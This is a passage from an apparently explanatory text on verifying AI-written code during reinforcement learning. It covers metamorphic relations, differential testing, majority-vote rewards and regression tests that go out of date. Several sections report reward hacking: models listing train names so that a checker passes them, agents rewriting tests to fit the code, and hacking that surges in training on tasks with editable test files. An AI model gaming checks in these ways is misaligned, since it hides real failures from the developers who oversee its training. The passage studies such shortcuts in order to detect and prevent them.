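Some of the metamorphic reward's advantage may come from giving partial credit on many more parts of the report, not from its terms for sameness and change. A comparison with a reward that gave as much partial credit but lacked those terms would have separated the two effects. The gain in fully correct lists of changes was also only about one point.

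Such learning can be lopsided, as it was in a single run with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The metamorphic reward raised the model's accuracy in naming edits from 24% to 34%, where guessing would give 25%. But all 81 correct answers came from pairs with a change, and the model named none of the 120 harmless edits correctly. On new types of rule system, its overall accuracy was no better than with the exact-match reward.

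*NormWorlds-CF* shows that a reward can require some reports to stay the same and others to change without the policy settling on one constant report, at least over 40 steps. It doesn't show that relations can replace a missing oracle, because its solver provides every right answer.

### Renaming the trains

Requiring sameness can be useful if the verifier also checks correctness. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. A model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier only checks that the rule gives every listed train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

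Helff and colleagues catch this by renaming every train and car, leaving colours and other properties unchanged, and applying the model's original rule to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 doesn't. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. Because the verifier checks the labels again after renaming, a constant rule such as "every train goes east" fails both times.

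The experiment tested models on 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 took four shortcuts, GPT-5 mini took 83 at its highest reasoning setting and none at its lowest, and GPT-5 nano took 368. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule about 3% of the time and took a shortcut 74% of the time, so roughly 96% of its passes there were false accepts. Some shortcuts looked like real rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars, each identified by name.

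None of the models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR took a shortcut. They conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR also took none, and they presume how OpenAI trained its models. In a closer comparison, OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, took 13.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that used the renamed puzzles. With the ordinary verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the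 verifier that used the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

This shows, though with only one run of each kind, that renaming removes the incentive to list names. It doesn't rule out other shortcuts. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its properties instead of its name ("three cars, the first red and short, the second blue …") and join the descriptions with "or". Renaming doesn't change the properties, so this list would pass both checks and the measured gap would still be zero. Testing the list on new trains would usually expose the shortcut.

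### Rewording answers for a reward model

Reward models can also be tested with relations. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing benchmark of paired answers, one known to be better than the other, and applies 28 transformations that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or renaming variables in code. A good reward model should still prefer the same answer.

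All the leading reward models tested, large and small, lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance under certain transformations. In the mathematics pairs, every good answer had its result in a box and every bad one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise the box. A policy trained on that reward model could increase its reward by putting its results in boxes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to compare its own reward models with older ones.

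Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. This cut the loss of accuracy on the harder chat questions from 16.6 points to 8.7. The training used only paraphrases, but it also helped against other transformations.

But the size of the drop in accuracy can mislead, just as agreement can, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would lose no accuracy when somebody reworded the answers. In the safety category, the new training reduced the drop from 9.2 points to 5.8, but only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs than on the transformed pairs, where it fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. Accuracy on transformed pairs did improve in the other three categories, by 3 to 4 points. Anyone who trains a reward model for consistency should therefore report its accuracy on transformed pairs as well as the drop.

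### In the reward or outside it

Helff and colleagues used the same relation differently in their two runs. In the first, the renamed puzzles were an audit that did not affect the reward, and they showed that something had gone wrong around step 250. In the second, the renamed puzzles were part of the reward. This prevented the problem, but the gap could no longer reveal shortcuts that still work after renaming.

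Unlike a check against stored answers, a relation check needs no expected output, so the verifier can generate new inputs each time it grades a program, and the agent can't pass by memorising results. The check requires at least one extra run. This usually takes little compute for a short program, but it may double the compute used for sampling when the relation applies to the model's own answers. In that case, a violated relation also doesn't show which answer was wrong, so a reward based on agreement penalises the right answer along with the wrong one.

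An audit can use weaker relations than a reward can. Invariance under shuffling would be a poor reward on its own, but a developer learns something useful if a policy trained on other tests suddenly starts violating it. An audit can also use relations suspected of being invalid, since a person can look at the failures before anything acts on them. Chuyifei Zhang's check of weak test suites was similarly kept outside the reward, and it predicted which tasks would reward wrong code.

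An audit can also help improve a policy without becoming part of the reward. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extracted simple rules from trained game-playing and driving policies, such as "go north when food lies north and nothing blocks the way". They used relations to extend each rule to similar situations, such as the same scene with the directions changed. Then they forced the policy to follow the extended rule and checked whether it earned more reward. If it did, the policy had failed to apply a behavior it already used well in other situations. The method found such weaknesses in eleven environments. Because policies were compared on the original reward, a bad relation couldn't make a worse policy look better.

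For a coding agent, it is sensible to divide the relations between the reward and a held-out audit. The reward should include relations that require outputs to change as well as relations that require them to stay the same, along with some tests with known answers. The audit's relations should cover different properties of the program, because Liu and colleagues found that similar relations tend to miss the same faults. A developer who changes the reward whenever a model fails the audit, or keeps only the versions that pass, is also selecting for models that satisfy the audit. This selection pressure is much weaker than that from millions of rewarded attempts, but after enough rounds the audit will need new relations too.

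## Differential testing: agreement between versions

A metamorphic relation compares a program's outputs on different inputs. A tester can also give the same input to two programs meant to do the same job and compare the results. In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed this for non-testable programs and called the second program a pseudo-oracle, since it serves as an oracle but may be wrong too. Ideally a different team writes it, perhaps in a different programming language, so it is less likely to contain the same mistakes.

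### From two versions to a vote

Barr and colleagues state the condition formally. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be separately produced versions of a program that return *o*₁ and *o*₂ for the same input *x*. The pseudo-oracle accepts if

o₁ = o₂, where f₁ ≠ f₂.

With *k* versions, the oracle counts how often the most common output occurs and accepts if the count reaches a threshold *t*. If *t* equals *k*, all versions must agree, while a threshold of just over half of *k* gives a majority vote. Engineers also use such votes outside testing, in N-version programming, where a system in service runs several versions and uses the output that most of them return.

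If only one output can be right, a disagreement proves that at least one version is wrong, though not which one. Agreement proves much less, because the versions may share an error. Some safety systems therefore act only on disagreement. Knight and Leveson give two examples from the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. If the two programs that controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310 kept disagreeing, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if the programs disagreed. A training pipeline could similarly leave out any attempt on which the versions disagree, but it would still reward the errors they share.

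### Why it works for compilers

William McKeeman named the method in "Differential Testing for Software" (1998), which describes tests of C compilers. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. Nobody can easily say what a long, randomly generated C program should print, but two correct compilers should make it print the same thing.

The best-known success is Csmith, which Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr presented in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith writes random C programs that end by printing a checksum of their variables. A tester compiles each program with several compilers and compares the checksums. In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and they never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong result.

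Three conditions make this work. First, all the compilers follow one written standard, which defines the right output for most programs. Csmith avoids generating programs that depend on operations the standard leaves undefined. Second, separate teams wrote many of the compilers. Third, a person investigates each disagreement before anyone changes a compiler, so a false alarm wastes some time but does no other harm.

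The invoice task does not meet the first condition, because the client never said how to order ties. One correct function may return B, C, A and another C, B, A. If a third function also returns B, C, A, a majority vote wrongly rejects the second.

A tester could follow Csmith's example and use only lists without ties. That removes the false alarms but also hides some real bugs. For instance, a function that files each invoice under its due date may overwrite one invoice with another due the same day, and only a list with ties would reveal this. Comparing the sequence of dates and the set of invoices would be better, but then somebody has to decide which differences matter, which is most of the work of writing a specification.

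### When versions fail together

Voting helps most when versions make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three versions is wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of inputs. A wrong majority occurs at most that often, because two wrong versions may return different outputs. If all three make the same errors, the majority is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the extra versions have achieved nothing.

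Even partial overlap between the versions' errors removes much of the benefit. If half of each version's errors occur on the same 5% of inputs and give the same wrong output, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on up to 5.8% of inputs. Adding versions reduces only the 0.8% that comes from independent errors, so the majority is still wrong on the shared 5%.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted 28th program.

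Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the versions failed independently. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

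The programmers had not copied from each other, and programs from the two universities, which are on opposite sides of the country, shared failures. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, to check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs.

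### The dispute over N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had followed a casual development process and that the acceptance tests were too small. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

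Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. A voter compares only the programs' outputs, and two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on the team, did test independence and also rejected it. The study is the stronger argument, since the critics had offered no measurement of joint failures that supported independence.

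The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group of three as failing whenever two members were wrong, even if their outputs differed. For a system in flight, the lack of a majority is a failure. An oracle could report "unknown" in that case, so Knight and Leveson's count may overstate how often voting would produce a wrong answer.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Single versions failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and groups of three on about 40. Their failure counts imply that groups of three independent versions would have failed on only about one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence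 for software that must almost never fail.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, which removes the main practical objection to N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to agents built on 23 models and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 ran on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

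The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the programs gave the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Elsewhere in the specification, two ways of comparing angles were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results after rounding, so programs could disagree with the trusted version even though their mathematics was sound.

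Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. Part of this gain was easy to get because one program caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs could outvote it. Most of the remaining failures came from errors that many programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 12 models and 224 programming problems. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more than that, and 72% did on tests of extreme or unusual inputs. Some of this overlap is inevitable because some tests are harder than others, but shared failures make voting between programs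 less reliable whatever their cause.

A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The models were mostly small or are now old, and the stronger ones shared fewer failures with other models. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, which is a bad sign for any method that takes all its votes from one model.

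### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 answers. This is a majority vote among versions, except that all the versions come from the policy being trained.

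The results were surprisingly good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the larger MATH-500. But the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo's AIME score fell from almost zero to zero.

A calculation shows why gains aren't guaranteed. Suppose there are two kinds of question. On ordinary ones, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On trick questions, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. If training treats each question separately, the most common answer to each eventually takes over. Agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one, is also the average reward.

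| Share of trick questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 70% | 55.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 70% | 39% | 30% | 49.5% | 100% |

The reward reaches 100% in all three cases, so a developer watching it couldn't tell a gain of 19 points from a loss of nine. The vote only makes the model consistent, which improves accuracy where the most common answer is right and removes the remaining correct answers where it is wrong.

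GRPO's scoring makes it hard to recover from a wrong consensus. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that as agreement grows, the advantage of agreeing shrinks towards zero and the penalty for dissent grows without limit. A single dissenting answer in a group of 64 gets an advantage of about −7.9. Under an ordinary verifier, a lone success gets a positive advantage of the same size, but here the only correct answer may be penalised. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) likewise describes this kind of training as a race between the leading answers that is decided early.

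### Why the votes often work anyway

The table can't explain all of Zuo and colleagues' results. Their models ended up more accurate than the original model's majority answers, which would be impossible if training only made the model settle on its initial majority answer to each question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on one question affects how the model answers others. In typical batches, a question's own answers accounted for less than 1% of the change in how the model answered it. On 76 questions with a wrong majority, the update from the whole batch still favoured correct answers 82% of the time.

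Their explanation depends on how errors add up. Each question pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and correct labels push partly in a common direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of questions, *B*. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with √*B* and becomes small relative to that of the correct labels in a large batch. But if wrong labels share a direction, their effect also grows in proportion to *B*, so increasing the batch size doesn't remove it.

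Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting correct labels. When they flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, the update kept its direction. It lost that direction when they flipped the same share by a rule that failed the longest correct answers and passed the shortest wrong ones. Majority-vote errors on mathematics problems had an effect similar to that of random flips. These results apply to a single update, and over a full training run the model trained with correct labels still did better on new problems.

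The influence between questions can also do harm. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes to it the collapse that often follows long training on majority votes, when the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Earlier work cited in the paper found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but that reward hacking consistently appeared with 512 or more. Although a large batch protects against unrelated errors, a large training set contains more questions on which a shared habit can be rewarded.

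Some remedies restore an outside check. In *JURY-RL*, the vote only proposes an answer, and a proof checker decides whether it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to correct popular wrong answers. Other remedies monitor the votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, to intervene before correct answers disappear. This may prevent a premature consensus, but it can't distinguish a stable majority that is right from one that is wrong.

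Majority rewards also need answers that a program can easily compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. *Learning on the Job* (2025) therefore didn't apply them to its coding benchmarks. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so they have to be compared by what they do.

### Comparing a patch with a trusted one

Every SWE-bench task comes with a second version that the policy didn't write, the original developer's fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used these fixes to examine three coding agents' patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. Those tests come only from the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the patches failed.

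Their tool PatchDiff then looked for further differences by finding functions that use the changed code and asking a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It ran each test 20 times on both patches to exclude those with unstable results. It found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. In one task, software for symbolic mathematics wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user turned automatic evaluation off. The agent's patch prevented the error by skipping the check in that setting. PatchDiff generated a test with an imaginary coordinate, which the developer's fix rejected and the agent's patch accepted.

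A difference doesn't prove an error, however. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand:

| Verdict after inspection | Patches |
|---|---|
| certainly wrong | 22 |
| certainly correct | 4 |
| impossible to decide from the available information | 51 |

The undecided patches mostly differed on details that the issues never mentioned. One issue asked for a way to save a figure without a crash. The agent's patch discarded the figure's link to its drawing area on saving, while the developer's fix kept the link available after reloading, and nobody had specified whether it should be kept. Two of the four correct patches differed from the developer's fix only because the developer had also changed something unrelated to the issue.

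If an agent lost its reward for every difference, training would punish at least these four correct patches and perhaps many of the 51. It would also teach the policy to guess at choices the task description leaves open. If differences did not affect reward, all 22 wrong patches would keep theirs. Extrapolating from the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. Extra changes caused 27% of the differences and missing changes caused 5%, so the agents' work has the same weakness that the frame problem creates in specifications.

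*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relies on people to judge the differences it finds. A language model writes additional tests for a task, and UTBoost flags any patch that behaves differently from the developer's fix on them. Two of the researchers then review the patches and tests to decide whether the original tests were inadequate. One flagged patch was supposed to let a curve-fitting function handle missing data. It passed the original test, in which both columns had gaps in the same rows, but stopped with an error when only one column had a gap.

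The review identified 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On the affected tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 passing patches in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller edition of the benchmark, and 92 of 584 in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues also fixed the software that reads test results, which had misread some test names. Together, these changes exposed 345 wrongly accepted patches in the two editions. OpenAI's earlier manual review for SWE-bench Verified, which involved 93 developers, had missed 26 of the tasks with inadequate tests.

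Differential testing worked for compilers partly because the versions had separate origins and a person investigated disagreements, and both conditions hold here. The shared standard is much weaker, because a short issue report replaces the C standard, and many disagreements have no clear answer. A person doesn't need to judge millions of training attempts, because once a reviewer confirms that a difference is an error, the new test can check every later attempt at that task automatically. If the reviewer can't decide, a developer can clarify the task or drop it from training. Writing the tests cost about $1.60 per task in UTBoost.

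UTBoost can find inadequate tests only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, because it needs a passing patch to compare with the developer's fix. A single review isn't enough, since the policy keeps producing new passing patches during training and somebody has to repeat the comparison on them.

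## Regression oracles and how they go out of date

For differential testing, the easiest second program to find is usually an older version of the first. A tester runs the older version on a set of inputs, stores the outputs, and later checks whether the new version still produces them. The stored outputs are called a regression oracle, after regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. Collecting the outputs takes little effort and no specification. Some tools store more than outputs. Barr and colleagues describe one, Orstra, that records the program's internal state while the old tests run and turns the records into assertions.

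This procedure doesn't check whether the old version was right. If the old invoice function loses every invoice due on 29 February, the stored outputs lack those invoices too, and the tests will fail when somebody fixes the bug.

### Three reasons to change a program

Whether the old oracle *D*_i still holds for the next version depends on why developers changed the program. Barr and colleagues distinguish three cases:

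- A correction leaves the requirements alone, so the oracle stays the same: D_{i+1} = D_i.
- A new feature adds cases that the old oracle didn't cover: D_{i+1} = D_i ∪ ΔD, where ΔD judges the new behaviour.
- Changed requirements override part of the old oracle: D_{i+1}(a) equals ΔD(a) wherever ΔD has a value, and D_i(a) everywhere else.

When requirements change, developers can't just add new tests to the old ones, because the old oracle accepts some behaviour that the new one rejects, or the reverse.

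The rule for corrections holds only if *D*_i describes what the program should do. A recording of the program's past behavior includes its bugs, so a correct fix has to contradict the recording wherever the bug appeared. A regression test may therefore fail because the new code is wrong, because the requirements have changed, or because the recording was already wrong. The test result looks the same in each case, so someone has to find the cause.

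### A new rule for tied invoices

Suppose the client finally decides that when invoices are due on the same day, the one for the larger amount goes first. In the earlier test input, A is due on 3 March and B and C are due on 1 March. Say B is for €200 and C is for €500. The old function used Python's built-in sort, which left the tied invoices in their original order, so it returned B, C, A. The right answer is now C, B, A.

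| Test | Old function | Function that follows the new rule | State of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C must give exactly B, C, A | passes | fails | broken |
| A, B, C must give dates in order, with no invoice lost or added | passes | passes | stale |
| A, B must give exactly B, A | passes | passes | still valid |
| A, B, C must give exactly C, B, A | fails | passes | missing until somebody writes it |

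The broken test, which used to reject only some correct functions, now rejects all of them, so β is 1 and Youden's index J is −α. Using it as a reward would make correct work rarer. The stale test checked ties completely when any order was acceptable. It still passes, but it gives the old function the same reward as the new one.

Stored answers go out of date especially easily. If each stored test lists ten invoices with due dates spread at random over 30 days, about 82% of the lists contain at least two invoices due on the same day. A single sentence from the client about how to order such invoices would then put most of the suite in doubt.

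### What developers do with old tests

Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012), in *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution*, compared the test suites of 88 versions of six Java programs. For each pair of successive versions, they ran the old tests on the new program and the new tests on the old program, which let them sort 17,427 changes by what each test did before and after.

| Change | Number |
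|---|---|
| new test | 9,775 |
| edit to a test that still passed | 3,990 |
| failing test deleted | 1,594 |
| failing test repaired | 1,121 |
| passing test deleted | 947 |

Developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, but Pinto and colleagues found little sign that they did so to get rid of inconvenient tests. About 93% of the deleted failing tests called code that no longer existed. The other 112 could still run, and the researchers judged all 30 that they inspected obsolete. One, from a charting program, checked that the year before 1900 was invalid, but the new version allowed it. With no useful tests in a sample of 30, up to about a tenth of the 112 could still have been useful. Most of the deleted passing tests had probably only been moved or renamed, since removing three quarters of them didn't reduce the share of the program's branches that the suite exercised.

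Developers rarely repaired a test just by changing its expected value. Only 111 of the 1,121 repairs changed assertions alone, while about half added a call to the program and about half removed one. These counts probably understate the number of repairs, because a developer may repair a test several times between two releases. For one of the programs, repairs made up 9% of changes between releases but 20% between builds a few weeks apart.

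Some of the 3,990 edits to passing tests corrected stale tests, and others were just tidying. The study can't count stale tests that nobody noticed.

### Tests that still pass

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TEBench, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents notice tests that have gone out of date. It contains 314 tasks from ten Java projects. Each task starts from a real change in which developers edited both the program and its tests. The agent receives the new program with the old tests and has to update the tests. Its choices count as right if the developers changed the same tests or added new ones in the same files.

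One task comes from jsoup, a library for reading web pages. A 12-line change altered how it indents some elements. Three tests failed because they were written for the old layout. A fourth, called `unwrap`, still passed because it removed line breaks before comparing the output, so it could no longer detect this kind of layout error. The developer rewrote that test to compare the formatted text and added another for the new indentation.

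Shang and colleagues ran seven combinations of agent software and model. They scored each combination by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's choices that were right) and recall (the share of the developers' changes that the agent found). Overall scores ranged only from 45.7% to 49.4%.

| Tests to find | Tasks that include them | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| broken | 172 | 59.9% |
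| missing | 199 | 52.9% |
| stale | 207 | 35.8% |

The agent Codex CLI's run on the jsoup task shows why the score for stale tests was low. It ran one group of tests, repaired the failure it saw and added a test of its own. Then it ran the full suite and found and repaired two more failures in another part of the project. It stopped when everything passed and the tests covered enough of the changed code. It never looked at `unwrap`, because nothing had failed there. Its instructions included a warning that passing tests were not enough and a suggestion to measure coverage, but a stale test can run the changed code without checking what it does.

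A simple program that flagged every test calling changed code found 59% of the stale tests, while the agents found 42% on average. However, fewer than 2% of the program's flags were right. A reviewer could still use the flags to decide where to look.

An F1 below 50% partly reflects disagreement with the developers, who may have overlooked stale tests or edited some tests as a matter of taste. The study's models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, are also weaker than today's. But any agent that waits for a failure before checking for stale tests will miss those that still pass. A training pipeline that reviews only the tasks its policy fails will also miss them, and they will keep rewarding outdated work.

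### Writing down whatever the code does

The fastest way to repair a failing regression test is to replace the expected output with the new one. *ReAssert*, by Daniel, Jagannath and colleagues, presents a tool that automates this. The tool reruns a failing test, records the values the program returns, and writes them into the assertions. In the paper's example, a shop has a buy-one-get-one-free coupon for pens, and a test expects two red pens to cost $3. The shop then limits the coupon to black pens, so the test fails, and the tool changes the expected price to $6.

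That is the right repair, but the tool would have made the same edit if a developer had broken the coupon by accident. In a larger trial, 834 of 1,598 automatically generated tests failed after a change to the shop's code, and the tool made all of them pass. Because the program's output alone can't justify an edit, Daniel and colleagues require a developer to approve each one. Approval helps only if people notice the bad edits. In a study cited by Barr and colleagues, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that a tool had inferred from the behaviour of Java programs.

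AI agents can do the same thing in more steps. *TEBench* instructed agents to make the tests "reflect current source behavior" and forbade them to edit the program. On the jsoup task, Codex CLI added a test that failed at first, then changed the test until it passed. The program was right in that case, but if it had been wrong, the same procedure would have recorded the bug as the expected behaviour. Across all tasks, the agents' tests scored between 88% and 99% for compiling and passing, but they had much less in common with what the developers wrote.

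These results explain how AI-written tests come to describe what code does instead of what it should do. They don't measure how often these tests record a bug as correct behavior, because *TEBench* uses code that developers had accepted. But if a model writes the tests for a training task by running a finished solution, mistakes in that solution can become part of the reward.

### Tests from old code changes

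Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench, but the tests also describe one particular solution. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the edition it had created to remove faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

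In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required solutions to match incidental details. One task asks for Python type hints to appear in diagrams, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that was not part of the task. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems with a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them.

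In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) examined all 500 tasks and found a mismatch between the issue and the code change in 68 of them, or 13.6%. In 30 of these, the developers' change was incomplete or introduced a new bug, and they had to correct it later. The benchmark still uses the flawed change as its reference. In 18, later discussion added necessary details or redefined the problem, but agents see only the original issue. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, 41.2% had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved.

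Both audits found that many unsolved tasks are faulty, but they count different things. Wang, Xu and He found only one task whose tests required exact wording that the issue didn't give, while OpenAI found 49 tasks (35.5%) with overly specific tests. OpenAI included requirements such as function names, and it looked only at tasks that a model had trouble with.

Some models can pass a strict test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the project. If such a test served as a reward, training would favour reproducing memorised details of the original project over correctly following the description.

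OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 broken tasks among 731, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The best model had meanwhile passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests accounted for only about 30 of the broken tasks the pipeline found, so the model must also have passed some with overly strict tests or with unclear or misleading instructions. Luck may explain some of those passes. According to The Decoder, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

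OpenAI attributes the strictness to the tests' original purpose, which was to check one specific change among people who had discussed it. Tests written to accept any valid solution can do better. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve had compared SWE-Bench Pro with its own benchmark, DeepSWE, on 30 tasks each. SWE-Bench Pro had a false accept rate of 8.5% and a false reject rate of 24%, while DeepSWE had 0.3% and 1.1%. The gap is large, though an AI model judged which patches were correct and Datacurve has an interest in the result.

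Developers can also filter mined tasks before training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes an AI judge that explores each task's code, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Its F1 against human labels was between 91% and 95% for clarity but only 75% to 81% for the match between tests and instructions. It did best on the match when it could see some examples and the original developers' fix. The checker that Wang, Xu and He built reached an accuracy of up to 92% on another set of tasks. Accuracy is a lenient measure here, since a checker that called every task in SWE-bench Verified sound would be right 86% of the time.

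Training on the filtered tasks improved Qwen-Turbo's scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left its score on SWE-bench Verified about the same. This is encouraging, but two of the three benchmarks have the same faults that the filter is meant to remove.

### When the task changes and when the policy changes

An oracle can go out of date because the task changed. The client's new rule for ties changes the ground truth *G* but not the stored tests *D*, so some verdicts that used to be right are now wrong, no matter who wrote the program. Developers have to find out what the client wants now and update the tests to match.

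An oracle can also decay because the policy improved. *G* and *D* stay the same, but more of the policy's programs are wrong in ways the tests miss, so the false accept rate on its current programs rises. In this case, developers should repair the check and leave the requirements unchanged.

Software engineers mostly study how test oracles go out of date when code or requirements change. This is often the smaller problem during a training run, because a mined task sits in a container with a fixed copy of the code and a fixed description. Many of its faults were already there when the task was built. In some tasks, discussion had already revised the issue, or the tests required a name that nobody could guess. In SWE-Bench Pro, the project histories contained the solutions before any model copied them. Calling all of these faults "outdated tests" hides the difference between a task that nobody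 can solve honestly and a task with a shortcut that nobody has taken yet.

### Repairing environments during training

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Tencent, November 2026), Lu, Mao and colleagues deal with decay caused by the policy. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 programming tasks with eight types of planted weakness, such as test files the agent could edit or answers it could read. Without countermeasures, there was little hacking for the first 50 steps. It surged around step 72, and by the last ten steps about two thirds of all attempts passed without solving the task. An audit in the first 50 steps could easily have missed the danger.

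Their method repairs the task while training continues:

1. The current version of the task scores every attempt, and the attempt keeps its reward even if it looks suspicious.
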